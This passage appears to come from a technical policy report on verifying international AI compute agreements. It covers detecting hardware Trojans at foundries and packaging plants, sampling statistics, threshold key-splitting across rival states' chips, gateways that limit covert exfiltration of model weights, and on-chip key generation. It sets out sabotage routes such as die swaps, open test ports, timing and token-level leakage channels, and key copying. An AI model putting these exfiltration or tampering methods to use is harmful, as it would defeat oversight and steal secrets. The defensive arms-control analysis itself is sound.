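Inspecting the masks also helps against the dopant-level Trojan of Becker and colleagues, which is very hard to see in a finished chip. Masks control which transistors receive which dopant, and a changed opening in one of these masks is as visible as any other mask change. A process engineer who alters the dose without changing a mask affects every transistor exposed in that step. This could make the chips unreliable, but it couldn't easily hold selected bits of a random number generator constant. To do that, a saboteur would need an extra mask or a machine that treats one small spot at a time. Such a machine is slow and would probably reach only a few chips.

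The inspectors should therefore concentrate on the places where a pattern reaches the wafer. Keeping two people at one post around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or between eight and nine people on 40-hour weeks. A delegation of 30, the INF limit, could cover three posts, such as the mask store, the lithography machines and the ion implanters that add the dopants. If the process has 600 steps and the run lasts 12 weeks, eight lots go through a total of about 57 steps a day. A small team could follow that many steps, but not all the steps for a factory's whole output.

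The records come from the factory's own computers, so the inspectors would again have to trust electronics supplied by the host. The delegations could attach their own tags to the wafer carriers and put their own cameras at the three posts, then compare the times with the factory's log. The foundry and its government would have to certify that equipment, and could delay it as the Soviets delayed CargoScan.

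### How many chips to open

The earlier formula for the chance of missing every altered chip, (1 − *f*)ⁿ, also gives the number of chips inspectors need to open, where *f* is the share altered and *n* the number opened. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip, 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ must reach 0.95, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*). The table applies this to a million modules. Its last column assumes one microscope running continuously and 25 hours of imaging per chip, roughly the rate for a million cells in the 28 nm test by Puschner and colleagues.

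| Share altered | Altered modules | Samples needed for 95% | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 10 months |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 8.5 years |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 | 85 years |

With ten microscopes, a state could examine 299 chips in one month and 2,995 in ten months. Looking for a hundred altered modules in a million would be impractical for anyone.

The inspectors must also be able to recognise the alteration in a sampled chip. If they have a 50 percent chance of doing so, their chance of catching it falls from 95 percent to 47.5 percent. This calculation assumes that their method reveals the change either on every altered chip or on none. If they instead had an independent 50 percent chance with each altered chip, 299 samples would still catch the change 78 percent of the time. The lower figure is safer for planning, because inspectors who miss one copy of a Trojan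 under a microscope tend to miss the others. Recognition rates depend on the manufacturing process and on whether the designers left out lookalike cells.

Sampling catches a change to the masks much more easily than it catches a few chips altered one by one. If every chip carries the change, inspectors need to open only one. But a mask for such a small chip holds about 80 copies of the design side by side, and a saboteur could alter just one of them. That would affect about 1.25 percent of the chips, and inspectors picking at random would need to open 239 for a 95 percent chance of including an altered one. If they instead take one chip from each of the 80 positions, they are certain to include the altered copy. They can also compare the 80 copies on the mask before production starts.

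Sampling by position doesn't help against chips that somebody alters individually or swaps in after the wafers are finished. The inspectors depend on the figures in the table and on the seals and counts to guard against those.

### Drawing the sample and the installed chips from one pool

These calculations fail if the factory knows in advance which chips the inspectors will study, because it could make those chips honestly and alter the rest. The delegations should therefore wait until the factory has finished the whole batch, register every chip, and then draw both the samples and the modules for installation from the same pool. They should repeat the draw after packaging, since a later draw covers more stages of production.

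*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from a workshop on cryptography, outlines a similar scheme for commercial security chips. The manufacturer registers every chip in a public record. A public source of random numbers selects some for destructive analysis and assigns the rest to buyers. The manufacturer might also plant a few altered chips, identified in a sealed list, to test whether the analysts are actually inspecting the chips.

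The workshop didn't settle on a protocol. One difficulty is that analysis destroys the evidence, so an analyst could falsely claim to have found a Trojan and nobody could check. This matters more between rival states, since one might want an excuse to leave the agreement. If the alleged change came from a mask, the other side can open another chip from the same position, but if it was found in only one chip, there may be no second example. The workshop suggested analysing chips in public, like a recount of votes, which would help. Each state could do most of its work privately but stop at the first suspicious finding and invite the other to watch the rest.

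Each state should pick its own samples, using its own random numbers, because it is the one that suffers if the choice is predictable. The two states should combine secret random numbers, as described earlier for FPGAs, to decide where the remaining modules go. If one state decided alone and had managed to alter a few chips, it could send them to the data centres where they would do the most damage. The samples should also leave the pool before anyone loads keys into them, or a state could take home a working module and extract its secrets.

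Random sampling can continue after the modules are installed. Harack and colleagues think that frequently inspecting every AI chip would be infeasible, but that a reasonable number of inspectors could manage random checks. Each year the verifier could choose some modules from the prover's data centres, and the prover would wipe the keys from those modules and hand them over for study. These samples would also reveal modules that somebody had replaced since the factory run.

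### What residence would cost, and what it would deter

A foundry has more to lose from resident inspectors than a missile plant whose inspectors stay outside. The machine settings in the production records are among its most valuable secrets, and other customers' wafers pass through the same machines. The foundry could cover those wafers and give the delegations only digital fingerprints of the settings, revealing a few of the actual settings when a delegation challenges them.

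Process engineers are best able to notice a suspicious step, but they are also best able to copy the process. Under the INF Treaty, each side could reject any resident inspector the other proposed. If a foundry's government used such a right to exclude every experienced engineer, the remaining inspectors would see wafers going in and out of machines without knowing whether anything was wrong. Contractors with technical and support skills filled up to 23 of the 30 American places at Votkinsk, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and a chip delegation would need specialists even more.

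Secrecy can defeat an inspection visit even between friendly states. In a joint exercise in 2010, Norwegians played inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site. The British withheld the building plans and described the building ambiguously, and safety rules reduced the inspectors' time. The inspectors left unsure how what they had seen fitted into the process they were supposed to verify. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that foreigners can enter such sites without learning their secrets, but that the two sides first need to agree on detailed procedures and probably make several preparatory visits.

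Disputes would also do more damage than they did at Votkinsk. A missile could wait in a heated building for eight days, but some steps in chipmaking have to follow one another within hours, or the wafer is ruined. The agreement should list the steps that may go ahead during a dispute, with the affected lot marked for heavier sampling. Otherwise either side could ruin a batch just by raising an objection.

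Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse at the Votkinsk missile plant, described 30 people living on about 2.5 acres, who had to ask a full day ahead to go out and always had an escort. The Americans kept inspectors there for more than two decades because the plant kept making missiles. Inspectors at a chip factory would stay for a much shorter time, since eight lots of wafers take about three months, and would have to return only for replacements.

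Random checks can deter a state from cheating even when they would probably miss it. If 1,000 modules in a million have been altered, a random sample of 299 has only a 26 percent chance of including one. If inspectors are sure to recognise an altered module in the sample, a state that weighs these odds would cheat only if the benefit of success were more than about a third of the harm from exposure. Taking a sample of that size every year for five years raises the chance to 78 percent.

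Deterrence also depends on showing who tampered with a chip. An SS-20 on a railcar at Votkinsk could only have been Soviet, but if both delegations had access to the wafers, each could blame the other for a Trojan. The Trojan's function would be a clue to who inserted it, since the verifier has more reason to steal model weights and the prover has more reason to falsify reports. Sealed masks and joint records would be better evidence, because they could show at which step the change was made and who was present.

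## Separate chips from each state, with results compared

Two states that can't agree on whose factory to trust can each make a chip in their own national foundry, even though the other state doesn't trust it. Both chips receive the same input, and a report counts only if both produce it. A cheat would have to corrupt both chips, and neither state would have to inspect the other's chip or watch its production.

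Comparing results protects the verifier against false reports, but it doesn't protect the prover, whose secrets pass through a chip that its rival made. Two ways to prevent leaks are to give each chip only part of a secret and to check everything that leaves the rival's chip.

### Dividing a key among several makers

*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cerulli and colleagues, 2017) describes a device called Myst that protects a private key even if some of its chips contain Trojans. The prototype has 120 smartcard chips in 40 groups of three. The chips in each group come from different manufacturers, and each chip holds only a share of the key.

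The chips generate the key together, using an elliptic curve. Multiplying a fixed point *G* on the curve by a secret number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible.

1. Each chip picks a random number *x*ᵢ, which is its share of the private key, and computes the point *Y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ*G*.
2. Each chip sends the others a hash of *Y*ᵢ, which commits it to that point.
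3. When all the hashes have arrived, the chips reveal their points, check them against the hashes and add them up. The total, *Y* = *xG*, is the public key. The private key *x* is the sum of the shares, but no chip ever computes it.

Without the second step, a rigged chip could wait for the other points and then choose its own so that the total matched a private key its maker already knew.

To sign a message, each chip picks a new random number *r*ᵢ and gives out the point *r*ᵢ*G*. The computer controlling the device adds these points to get *R*, and hashing *R* with the message gives a number *ε*. Each chip then returns *σ*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ*ε*. The signature is *ε* together with *σ*, the sum of these values. Anyone can check it with the public key *Y* by computing *σG* + *εY*, which should equal *R*, and confirming that hashing the result with the message gives *ε*.

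The chips can also decrypt a message without combining their shares. The encryption of a message *M* consists of two points, *C*₁ = *sG* and *C*₂ = *M* + *sY*, where *s* is a random number chosen by the sender. Each chip uses its share *x*ᵢ to return −*x*ᵢ*C*₁, and adding these results to *C*₂ gives *M*.

The prototype took 119 milliseconds to decrypt, and using more chips in a group added less than 0.8 percent. Signing took 517 milliseconds regardless of group size. Generating a key took 303 milliseconds longer with three chips than with one. With all 40 groups working, the prototype performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second, so a single group would be enough for a module that signs a few reports an hour.

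For a treaty, a group could contain one American and one Chinese chip. Each would compute the report independently and help sign only that result. A valid signature would then prove that the two results matched, without a separate comparing chip that somebody would have to make. Myst's own chips instead sign whatever an authorised computer sends. Mavroudis and colleagues also assume that the chips run trusted software and that a trusted operator chooses them. Two states would have to replace that operator, for example by each loading its own chip with software that both had reviewed.

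### Why rivals may be better partners than companies

Myst keeps its key secret as long as at least one chip in the group is uncompromised. If each maker's chips have an independent probability *p* of being compromised, the probability that all *k* makers' chips are compromised is *p*ᵏ. With three makers and a 10 percent risk for each, it is 0.1 percent. This risk falls exponentially with the number of makers, while the cost rises linearly.

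Commercial makers may not be independent of one another. They can share a foundry or buy circuit blocks from the same supplier, and one intelligence service could approach several of them. Mavroudis and colleagues suggest manufacturers including NXP, STMicroelectronics, Infineon and Samsung. All four are headquartered in Europe or South Korea, so China might suspect that the United States could influence every one.

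Myst also works if every chip is compromised, provided that the attackers don't all collude, which suits rival states. China would assume that the American chip was compromised and set that probability at 1. If it thought there was a 2 percent chance that the United States had also compromised the Chinese chip, its total risk would be 1 × 0.02, or 2 percent. The American chip would neither add to China's protection nor weaken it, and the same would be true of the Chinese chip for the United States.

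### Newer ways to sign together

Two states shouldn't copy Myst's signing method unchanged. Its security proof covers only a constant number of signing requests, but the prototype prepares thousands of random points in advance to save time. *A Gentle Introduction to Blind signatures* (2025) describes an attack on related schemes in which a dishonest participant combines many unfinished signatures into a valid signature that the honest signer never approved. Myst appears to have the same weakness. *SHINE* (Dufka, Sedlacek and Svenda, 2022) proposes a newer scheme for smartcards that also works with MuSig2, a standard scheme designed to resist this attack.

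A large quantum computer would break any of these elliptic-curve schemes. Researchers have developed joint signing for lattice-based signatures, which should resist quantum computers, and the recipient can check the joint signature with ordinary software. But according to *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026), one such scheme, Threshold Raccoon, needs a trusted party to generate the key, and rival states have no such party. It would be simpler for each chip to sign the report with its own key and for the recipient to require both signatures. The chips could also use different algorithms, the precaution suggested earlier for FPGAs.

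### Checking what leaves the rival's chip

Dividing a key doesn't hide the traffic, because a chip has to read data to hash it. Cankaya and colleagues propose a Secure Gateway Device that sits on the links between an AI cluster and the outside world. Their design lets the verifier's chip read the prover's traffic but checks everything the chip sends out.

1. An active warden rewrites the parts of each packet in which the prover could hide a message, such as port numbers. Where the new values must be random, the two states combine secret numbers, as in the FPGA scheme. The warden also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries less information.
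2. An optical splitter copies the traffic to the verifier's hashing chip, which computes a fingerprint of each group of packets.
3. The chip sends only these hashes towards the verifier. Another splitter gives the prover a copy, and the prover recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic. If the chip has added or changed anything, the two won't match.
4. A relay controlled by the prover converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends the hashes on at times the verifier's chip can't control. This removes messages hidden in the timing or other properties of the light. A further splitter lets the verifier's equipment check that the relay hasn't altered the hashes.
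5. The verifier stores the hashes, and the prover stores the traffic or keeps the means to reproduce it exactly.

The verifier can later challenge any hash. In Cankaya's wider design, the challenge travels over a one-way link to an isolated room in the prover's data centre. The room holds at least three small computer clusters from different supply chains, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The prover supplies the matching traffic, and each cluster checks it against the hashes, repeats the AI calculation and applies the agreement's rules. A verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and both states receive it.

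Repeating the calculation needs a fast accelerator, which a state may not be able to make at home. Cankaya therefore pairs an untrusted accelerator with a small trusted chip, an idea similar to using older chips to check faster ones. The small chip sends the accelerator the inputs but not the prover's claimed result, then compares the two results itself. Without the claimed result, the accelerator can't copy it. The accelerator could still make a prearranged error that the prover also built into its claim, so the verifier should choose its accelerators from a source the prover can't predict.

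### How much could still get out

The comparison works best if repeated calculations match to the last bit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that two common programs for running AI models can do this without slowing down, if the auditor has the right information about the original run. Training a model is harder to repeat exactly than running one.

If the auditor accepts approximate matches, the prover can hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the small piece of text that a model produces at each step. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Faking hardware failures would add only about a kilobit a day. The gateway makes it harder to get the results of forbidden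 work out of the cluster, but it doesn't stop the work itself.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar system, which measures how well a permitted calculation predicts each output. The recalculation could run in an enclosure controlled by either side, or the prover could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a result is correct without revealing the data behind it. With such a proof, the verifier's computer would not need to read the prover's secrets, but these proofs are slow to produce. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters.

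Nobody has yet demonstrated the gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

### What both sides must still inspect

| Part | What it must do | How the states can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Optical splitters | Give both sides the same signal | Examine the joined glass fibres under a microscope |
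| One-way links | Carry data in one direction only | Confirm that the receiving end has no laser, and watch for light coming back |
| Enclosures and cables | Prevent traffic from bypassing the splitters | Guard the building, inspect the cabling and monitor for radio and sound signals |

The optical parts have no logic that could hide a triggered Trojan. Cankaya suggests that if inspectors need to cut a part open, it should be quick to replace, so that they can take it to a laboratory without warning.

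Each state still has to trust its own electronics. A receiver for a fast optical link contains a sophisticated signal processor, and Cankaya says securing one well enough for even a single country's security agencies takes years. A state could buy receivers from several suppliers and compare them, but it would again have to ask whether the suppliers are independent.

The evaluation room needs the strictest guarding. Leaks of a few bits a second from the AI cluster may be harmless, but in the evaluation room the verifier controls programmable computers that work directly on the prover's secrets. The room could at least be small, perhaps three server racks.

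### Is a jointly trusted chip worth pursuing?

Cankaya recommends that researchers "strongly de-prioritize" work on general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rivals can both trust. Cankaya cites the dopant-level Trojan and says arms-control researchers have managed to build jointly trusted electronics only with extremely simple chips. An agreement might also need equipment within weeks or months, which is too soon to design and manufacture a new chip. Scher and Thiergart partly support this position, suggesting that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the AI hardware is insecure.

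This is a strong argument against trying to verify an accelerator with billions of transistors, but a weaker one against verifying a small controller made with an older process, which inspectors can compare with a public layout. Comparison also depends on people guarding the splitters and cables, which some agreements couldn't provide everywhere. Small or remote sites may have no guards from either side. If the prover expelled the verifier's staff during a dispute, the verifier could no longer rely on the comparisons, whereas a sealed module might keep working.

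Enforcement is the best reason to keep working on a jointly trusted chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes agreements that only verify compliance, leaving states to retaliate against violations, from those that enforce rules. Separate chips suit verification alone, but enforcement needs something like Petrie and Aarne's sealed module, which can disable its accelerator.

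Suppose that module contained one chip from each state. If either chip could stop the accelerator, the verifier could shut down its rival's AI whenever it liked. If stopping it required both chips, the prover could always use its own to block a shutdown. Adding a third country's chip and taking a majority vote would let that country decide every dispute. A single chip that both states trusted would avoid this problem, as long as they also agreed on the rules it enforced.

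States can combine the two approaches. Cankaya and colleagues say that transparent designs and supply chains would strengthen their system, although it doesn't depend on them. For an agreement that only requires compliance checks, comparison is the more sensible place to start.

### When the results differ

The verifier can build its chip to leak information by giving a wrong answer. The comparison then fails without a verdict, and the verifier learns one bit. It can learn more if it knows which comparison failed. With 1,000 numbered checks a day, the choice of which one to spoil can carry about 10 bits, so 26 failures could reveal a 256-bit key. Announcing only once a day whether any check had failed would reduce the leak to one bit a day. Cankaya also proposes an agreed limit on failures, beyond which the states would investigate.

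Any state whose chip must take part can also halt the system. Adding spare groups to Myst wouldn't prevent this, because every group would contain a chip from the same dishonest maker. Mavroudis and colleagues note that a lower threshold would help, such as requiring only two of three chips to sign. But then the American chip and a third country's chip could sign without China's.

Accidental faults make deliberate ones harder to recognise. If 1 percent of chips fail each year and every module needs two working chips, about 2 percent of modules will stop each year, or about 55 a day in a fleet of a million.

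A third computer can repeat the calculation to find out which chip was wrong, but not why. The cause might be a cosmic ray, a manufacturing defect or a Trojan. The prover, which has the verifier's chip in its building, might also have disturbed it with heat or a change in voltage to make it look unreliable. Cankaya wants the states to measure the normal rate of false alarms before deployment and to agree on how an investigation would proceed. A state could still hide deliberate faults by keeping them within the normal rate.

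### Flaws in both chips

The risk is *p*ᵏ only if the makers fail independently. If there is also a probability *c* that all the chips share a flaw, the total risk becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ᵏ. With three makers, *p* at 10 percent and *c* at 1 percent, the risk rises from 0.1 to 1.1 percent, and adding more makers can't bring it below 1 percent.

Both teams might use the same sabotaged design software, or copy a circuit with the same undiscovered bug. The agreed procedure may also be faulty, and two perfectly made chips will both follow it. Dufka and colleagues warn that a flaw in the procedure can defeat a scheme even when its devices and software differ.

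This conflicts with using one open layout. A single public design is easier to examine, but every chip made from it has the same design flaws. The states could instead agree on the exact outputs and have separate teams design the chips with different tools. They could still publish both designs, though reviewers would have to examine two instead of one.

### States that don't make their own chips

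A state without a suitable foundry has to decide whose chip to rely on. If it wants to know whether the United States and China are complying, it could require reports signed by both an American and a Chinese chip. This would protect it unless the two powers colluded, which they might do if both wanted to hide the same kind of AI work from everyone else.

Such a state could also design a simple chip, have it made abroad on a shared wafer run, and compare samples with its own layout. Several small states could pool their money and inspectors to supply the third cluster in Cankaya's evaluation room. That would give them a direct part in the checks, if they could agree on which of them should build the cluster.

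## Packaging, assembly and test

A foundry produces wafers of untested chips that must still be cut apart, packaged and tested. Another plant usually does this work, often in another country and under another owner. Workers there handle each die separately, so they can alter only one module. This kind of tampering threatens the prover most, and random sampling is least likely to catch it.

### From wafer to shipped chip

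| Step | What the plant does | What a dishonest plant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Touches needles to every die and records passes and failures on a wafer map | Record good dies as failures and keep them |
| Dicing | Grinds the wafer thinner and saws it into dies | Swap dies once they are loose |
| Die attachment | Glues each good die to a metal frame or a small circuit board | Attach a different die, or add a second one |
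| Bonding | Joins the die's contact pads to the package's pins with fine wires or solder | Reroute a connection, or wire up a test pad that should stay unconnected |
| Encapsulation | Seals the die in opaque plastic | Hide any of the changes above |
| Final test | Repeats the electrical checks and turns off test access | Leave test access open, or report good chips as scrap |
| Shipment | Marks, packs and sends the chips | Swap chips or print false date codes |

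A packaging plant can add a second die that serves the same purpose as a Trojan. Rekhi and colleagues write that nobody can insert a Trojan after packaging begins, but that is true only of the genuine die. The plant could wire the pins to the added die, which would pass signals on to the genuine one. The added die couldn't forge a signature because it wouldn't have the key, but it could feed the genuine die false data. The genuine die would then measure that data and sign a false report.

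False scrap is hard to notice. The eight lots in the supervised run described earlier hold about 1.2 million dies of 10 mm². If 5 percent normally fail, there are 60,000 rejects, and falsely rejecting 6,000 good dies would raise the failure rate by only half a percentage point. A thief could build these dies into altered modules that would pass any inspection of the silicon. Factories also change results for legitimate reasons. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*, they analyse the measurements after testing and may then reject a die that had passed.

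### Why testers need so much trust

A chip's flip-flops normally connect through its logic. In test mode, the chip links them into long chains, called scan chains. The tester shifts in a pattern, lets the chip run for one clock cycle and shifts out the result. This finds manufacturing faults quickly, but it also lets the tester put the chip into almost any state and read the data it holds, including a key in use.

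Testers often also give the chip its identity. Lee Harrison of the design-software company Siemens EDA told Semiconductor Engineering that the test program does this only after a chip has passed, because there is no point in identifying a bad one. If the program also loads a private key, whoever runs the test can keep a copy.

Rekhi and colleagues call testing security-critical because a compromised test lets faulty or Trojan-infected chips into circulation. For a verification module, an open test port may be the greater danger, because the prover has the module in its own building and could read out the signing key through the port. Inspectors who compared the silicon with the agreed layout would not detect this, since the attack doesn't change the silicon.

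The usual remedy is a fuse on the chip that the plant blows after the final test. But the plant might not blow it, and a skilled attacker can sometimes bridge a blown fuse. A more thorough method is to route the test connections through the narrow strip between neighbouring dies, so that the saw cuts them when it separates the dies. The packaged chip then has only its built-in self-test, and Becker and colleagues designed their dopant-level Trojan to pass that kind of test.

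### Where the work is done

China and Taiwan dominate outsourced packaging and test. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, counts more than 150 outsourced plants in China, more than 130 in Taiwan and more than 60 in all of Southeast Asia. Its database covers over 820 plants worldwide, including those chipmakers run for themselves. These counts do not account for plant size.

Market share follows a similar pattern. Companies based in Taiwan and China hold over 70 percent of the outsourced market, according to Zeng's *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (2026), though some of their plants are in other countries. Malaysia's investment authority claims that the country does 13 percent of the world's packaging and test work, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Malaysia attracts semiconductor investments*. Go-international, an Austrian trade-promotion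 service, applies the same percentage to outsourced capacity alone, so the figure is best treated as rough.

The two largest locations for chip packaging, assembly and test are China, which is one of the likely rivals, and Taiwan, which China claims. Malaysia is the most obvious compromise, but foreign companies own many of its plants.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, by the billion, many of them for cars. It is based in the Netherlands, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, and has wafer factories in Hamburg and Manchester. Most of its packaging was in China. According to Wingtech's chairman, cited by S&P Global, mainland China had about 80 percent of the capacity for finished products in mid-2025, and one plant in Dongguan had 70 percent of that. The Dongguan plant therefore had about 56 percent of the total, close to the half reported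 in Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025).

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister took the power to block or reverse company decisions, using a law that no minister had invoked since 1952. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites concerns that the chief executive had improperly transferred technology, money and product assets to a foreign entity. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended him and put almost all the voting rights attached to Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator.

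China had already responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's products from October 4, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia Warns of China chip risks; German auto industry responds* (2025). The Dutch government could protect the factories in Europe, but it could not get chips made from European wafers out of Dongguan. The shortage forced Honda to suspend production at some factories.

Nexperia then lost control of the Dongguan plant. In its *Update on company developments* (2025), Nexperia accused its Chinese units of ignoring instructions, refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts. It stopped supplying wafers to the plant on October 26 and said it couldn't guarantee the authenticity or quality of anything the plant had delivered since October 13. Customers could recognise the doubtful chips by a date code of week 42 or later, according to The Standard's *Nexperia unsure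 if and when China unit will send chips*. Packaging plants normally apply such codes themselves, so customers were relying on the plant to label its chips honestly.

Both governments eased their measures in November 2025, but the company stayed split. The Chinese unit began making the same types of product from other wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia China claims to be making chips using 12-inch wafers* names a Shanghai factory run by the suspended chief executive as the most likely supplier. DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the unit said it had complete Chinese supply chains for two product lines. The Dutch side is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

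The courts have not settled the dispute between Nexperia and Wingtech. On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court barred Wingtech from obstructing Nexperia's business and ordered it to drop two claims in a Dongguan lawsuit. Wingtech says that the fines could reach €300 million, that it will appeal, and that the ruling has no legal effect in China (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Nexperia recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion in its 2025 accounts after it lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026).

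The Nexperia dispute is about ownership and supply, not Trojans, but the company that controlled the European wafer factories could not stop a packaging plant from using other silicon in the same types of products. A state that made the wafers for a verification module could face the same problem if its rival's plant packaged them. Controlling the wafers did give the Dutch side some leverage, since the Dongguan plant was still only gradually recovering its output in September 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. But that leverage could only slow the plant, and it gave customers no way to know what was inside a finished chip.

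### Checking a finished package

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray image compared with a reference | Added dies; missing or rerouted wires | A substitute die with the same size and pads; changes within the silicon |
| Weight | Large additions | A small added die |
| Electrical signature, such as power draw or the load on each pin | Some added or substituted circuits | Circuits that stay off until triggered; differences smaller than normal variation |
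| Die serial numbers | Missing, duplicated or unregistered dies | A copied number; an added die beside a genuine one |
| Reconciling wafer maps with chips and scrap | Missing dies | One-for-one swaps; good dies recorded as scrap, unless somebody retests them |
| Permanently disabling test modes | Later use of the known test port | A hidden second port; secrets that somebody has already read |
| Opening random samples | Most changes to the package, and some to the die | Alterations to only a few modules |

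X-rays are the most useful of these for the prover because they do no visible damage, so they can be used on every module. At five seconds each, a million modules would take one machine 58 days, or eight machines about a week. Metal absorbs X-rays far more than silicon or plastic does, so the image shows the wires but not the transistors. Both delegations should watch the plant assemble some modules, X-ray them to get the reference image, and then open them.

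Weighing a package is nearly useless against a careful attacker. An added die with an area of 1 mm² and a thickness of 0.1 mm weighs about 0.23 milligrams but displaces about 0.2 milligrams of plastic. The package therefore gains roughly 0.03 milligrams, while a package 7 mm square weighs more than 100 milligrams.

Tracking chips by serial number works only if the records are reliable. Semiconductor Engineering warns that people can copy or alter ordinary identifiers, and describes a stronger system in which each factory signs a certificate that refers to the previous one. The foundry would sign for the wafer and the packaging plant for the chip. For a treaty, both delegations should sign too, and they should read the serial numbers themselves before the wafers leave the foundry. They would probably have to bring much of their own tracking equipment, since industry experts told the magazine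 that packaging plants lag behind wafer factories in traceability.

Scrap is easier to control if the delegations act while the rejected dies are still on the sticky film that holds a sawn wafer. The plant picks off the good dies and leaves the rejects in their original positions, so inspectors can photograph the film, compare it with the wafer map, retest some of the rejects and watch the plant crush them all.

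### One die or several

All these checks work best on a package with one die. In a stack, the upper dies cover the lower ones, and their wires overlap in an X-ray image. A three-dimensional scan can separate them but takes much longer. Nitza Basoco of the test-equipment company Teradyne told Semiconductor Engineering that a package might hold ten dies, each with its own identifier, and that stacking may make some of the identifiers physically unreadable. Each die may also come from a different foundry, with its own inspectors and records. Two states that chose a stack would have less published work to build on, since NSA's 2026 guidance for custom chips mainly covers single dies.

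Designers might still want a second die for flash memory, which none of the three open design kits described earlier offers. They would do better to put the memory in its own package on the circuit board and have the controller encrypt and authenticate everything it stores there. The controller would also need a permanent counter of its own, or the prover could replace the memory's contents with an older copy.

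### A package both sides can inspect

A wafer-level chip-scale package is probably the best choice for the controller that holds the keys. The plant adds a thin layer of wiring and small solder balls to the dies while they are still on the wafer, then saws the wafer into finished chips. The balls attach directly to a circuit board. This process skips die attachment, wire bonding and moulding, which leaves almost nowhere to hide a second die. At a common spacing of 0.4 mm, a 10 mm² chip has room for about 49 balls, enough for a controller that signs a few reports an hour.

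This package also suits the safer way of closing test access, in which the plant does all its scan testing on the whole wafer and the saw then cuts the test connections. The chip's self-test can check for damage from sawing, and nobody needs to load secrets before the cut.

The back of the chip is bare silicon, so inspectors could use Huang's infrared method on as many modules as they liked. But the prover could also attack the chip through its back, for example with a laser, so the module would depend even more on its tamper-proof enclosure. If the two states doubted the enclosure, they could instead use a single die in a plastic package with gold or copper wires, and X-ray every package.

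A chip that hashes the traffic on a fast link needs many more connections than the controller. It would normally sit on a small circuit board with several layers of wiring, which are harder to inspect. It should be packaged separately from the controller and hold no signing key. The controller would still sign the hashes it received even if they were false, so inspectors should open more samples of the hashing chip than of the controller.

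Someone could slip a thin circuit between a chip and the module's main board, so the delegations should X-ray the assembled boards too. Some foundries can add the solder balls, test the wafers and saw them on site. At one of these, the delegations could follow the eight lots from the first mask through sawing without sending them to another plant.

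## Generating keys so that the factory never holds them

A module that leaves the packaging plant unaltered is still worthless if somebody has a copy of its private signing key. The key is used to show that a report came from a particular chip, so anyone with a copy can sign reports as that chip.

A prover with a copy of the chip's key could report permitted work while its accelerators did something else, and a verifier with one could forge evidence that its rival had committed a violation. If other machines use the chip's keys to send it encrypted data, whoever stole the keys can read that too. Flashbots describes users who think they are sending secrets to a secure chip while an adversary decrypts them elsewhere. Copying a key leaves no mark on the chip, so inspectors have no physical change to look for, as they would with a Trojan.

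### Loading keys from outside

Chips usually get their keys by key injection, in which a factory computer generates the key pair and a programming station writes the private half into the chip's fuses or memory, often during testing. Richardson (2026), in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*, a draft for the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), classifies the common methods. Manufacturers like injection because a factory computer can have a better source of randomness than a small chip, and because they can prepare certificates in advance without holding up the production line. However, the IRTF draft warns that staff or anyone who compromises the equipment could see the keys. Installing each key at once and never storing it makes the exposure much shorter, but a rival state cannot check that the factory kept no copy.

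In another method, the chip's supplier puts a secret seed into each chip and sends a copy to the company that builds the device, often by courier. The chip and the company then compute the same key pair from the seed, and the company is supposed to destroy its copy of the private key. This method adds a second party that could keep a copy of the private key.

Nuclear inspectors have moved away from loading signing keys into seals. In *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, Coram, Hymel and colleagues describe four generations of electronic seals from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In the first, somebody loaded two secret keys into each seal by hand and entered the same keys in the inspectorate's computer. The same key made and checked a signature, so anyone who stole it from the seal or the computer could forge messages. From the second generation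 on, each seal generated its own signing key pair and kept the private key inside. But the older design's simpler electronics were easier to take apart and check for hidden features, which is an advantage for a treaty.

### Making the key on the chip

A chip can make a private key using a random number generator that measures electrical noise. It then computes the matching public key and releases only the public key. Flashbots suggests connecting the key storage only to the generator, so that nobody can write a known key into it.

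The chip needs the same key after losing power, and fuses are a common way to store it. But blown fuses are large enough to see under a microscope. Bellemare therefore prefers a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a value from random manufacturing variation, so the chip can regenerate the key at every start instead of storing it.

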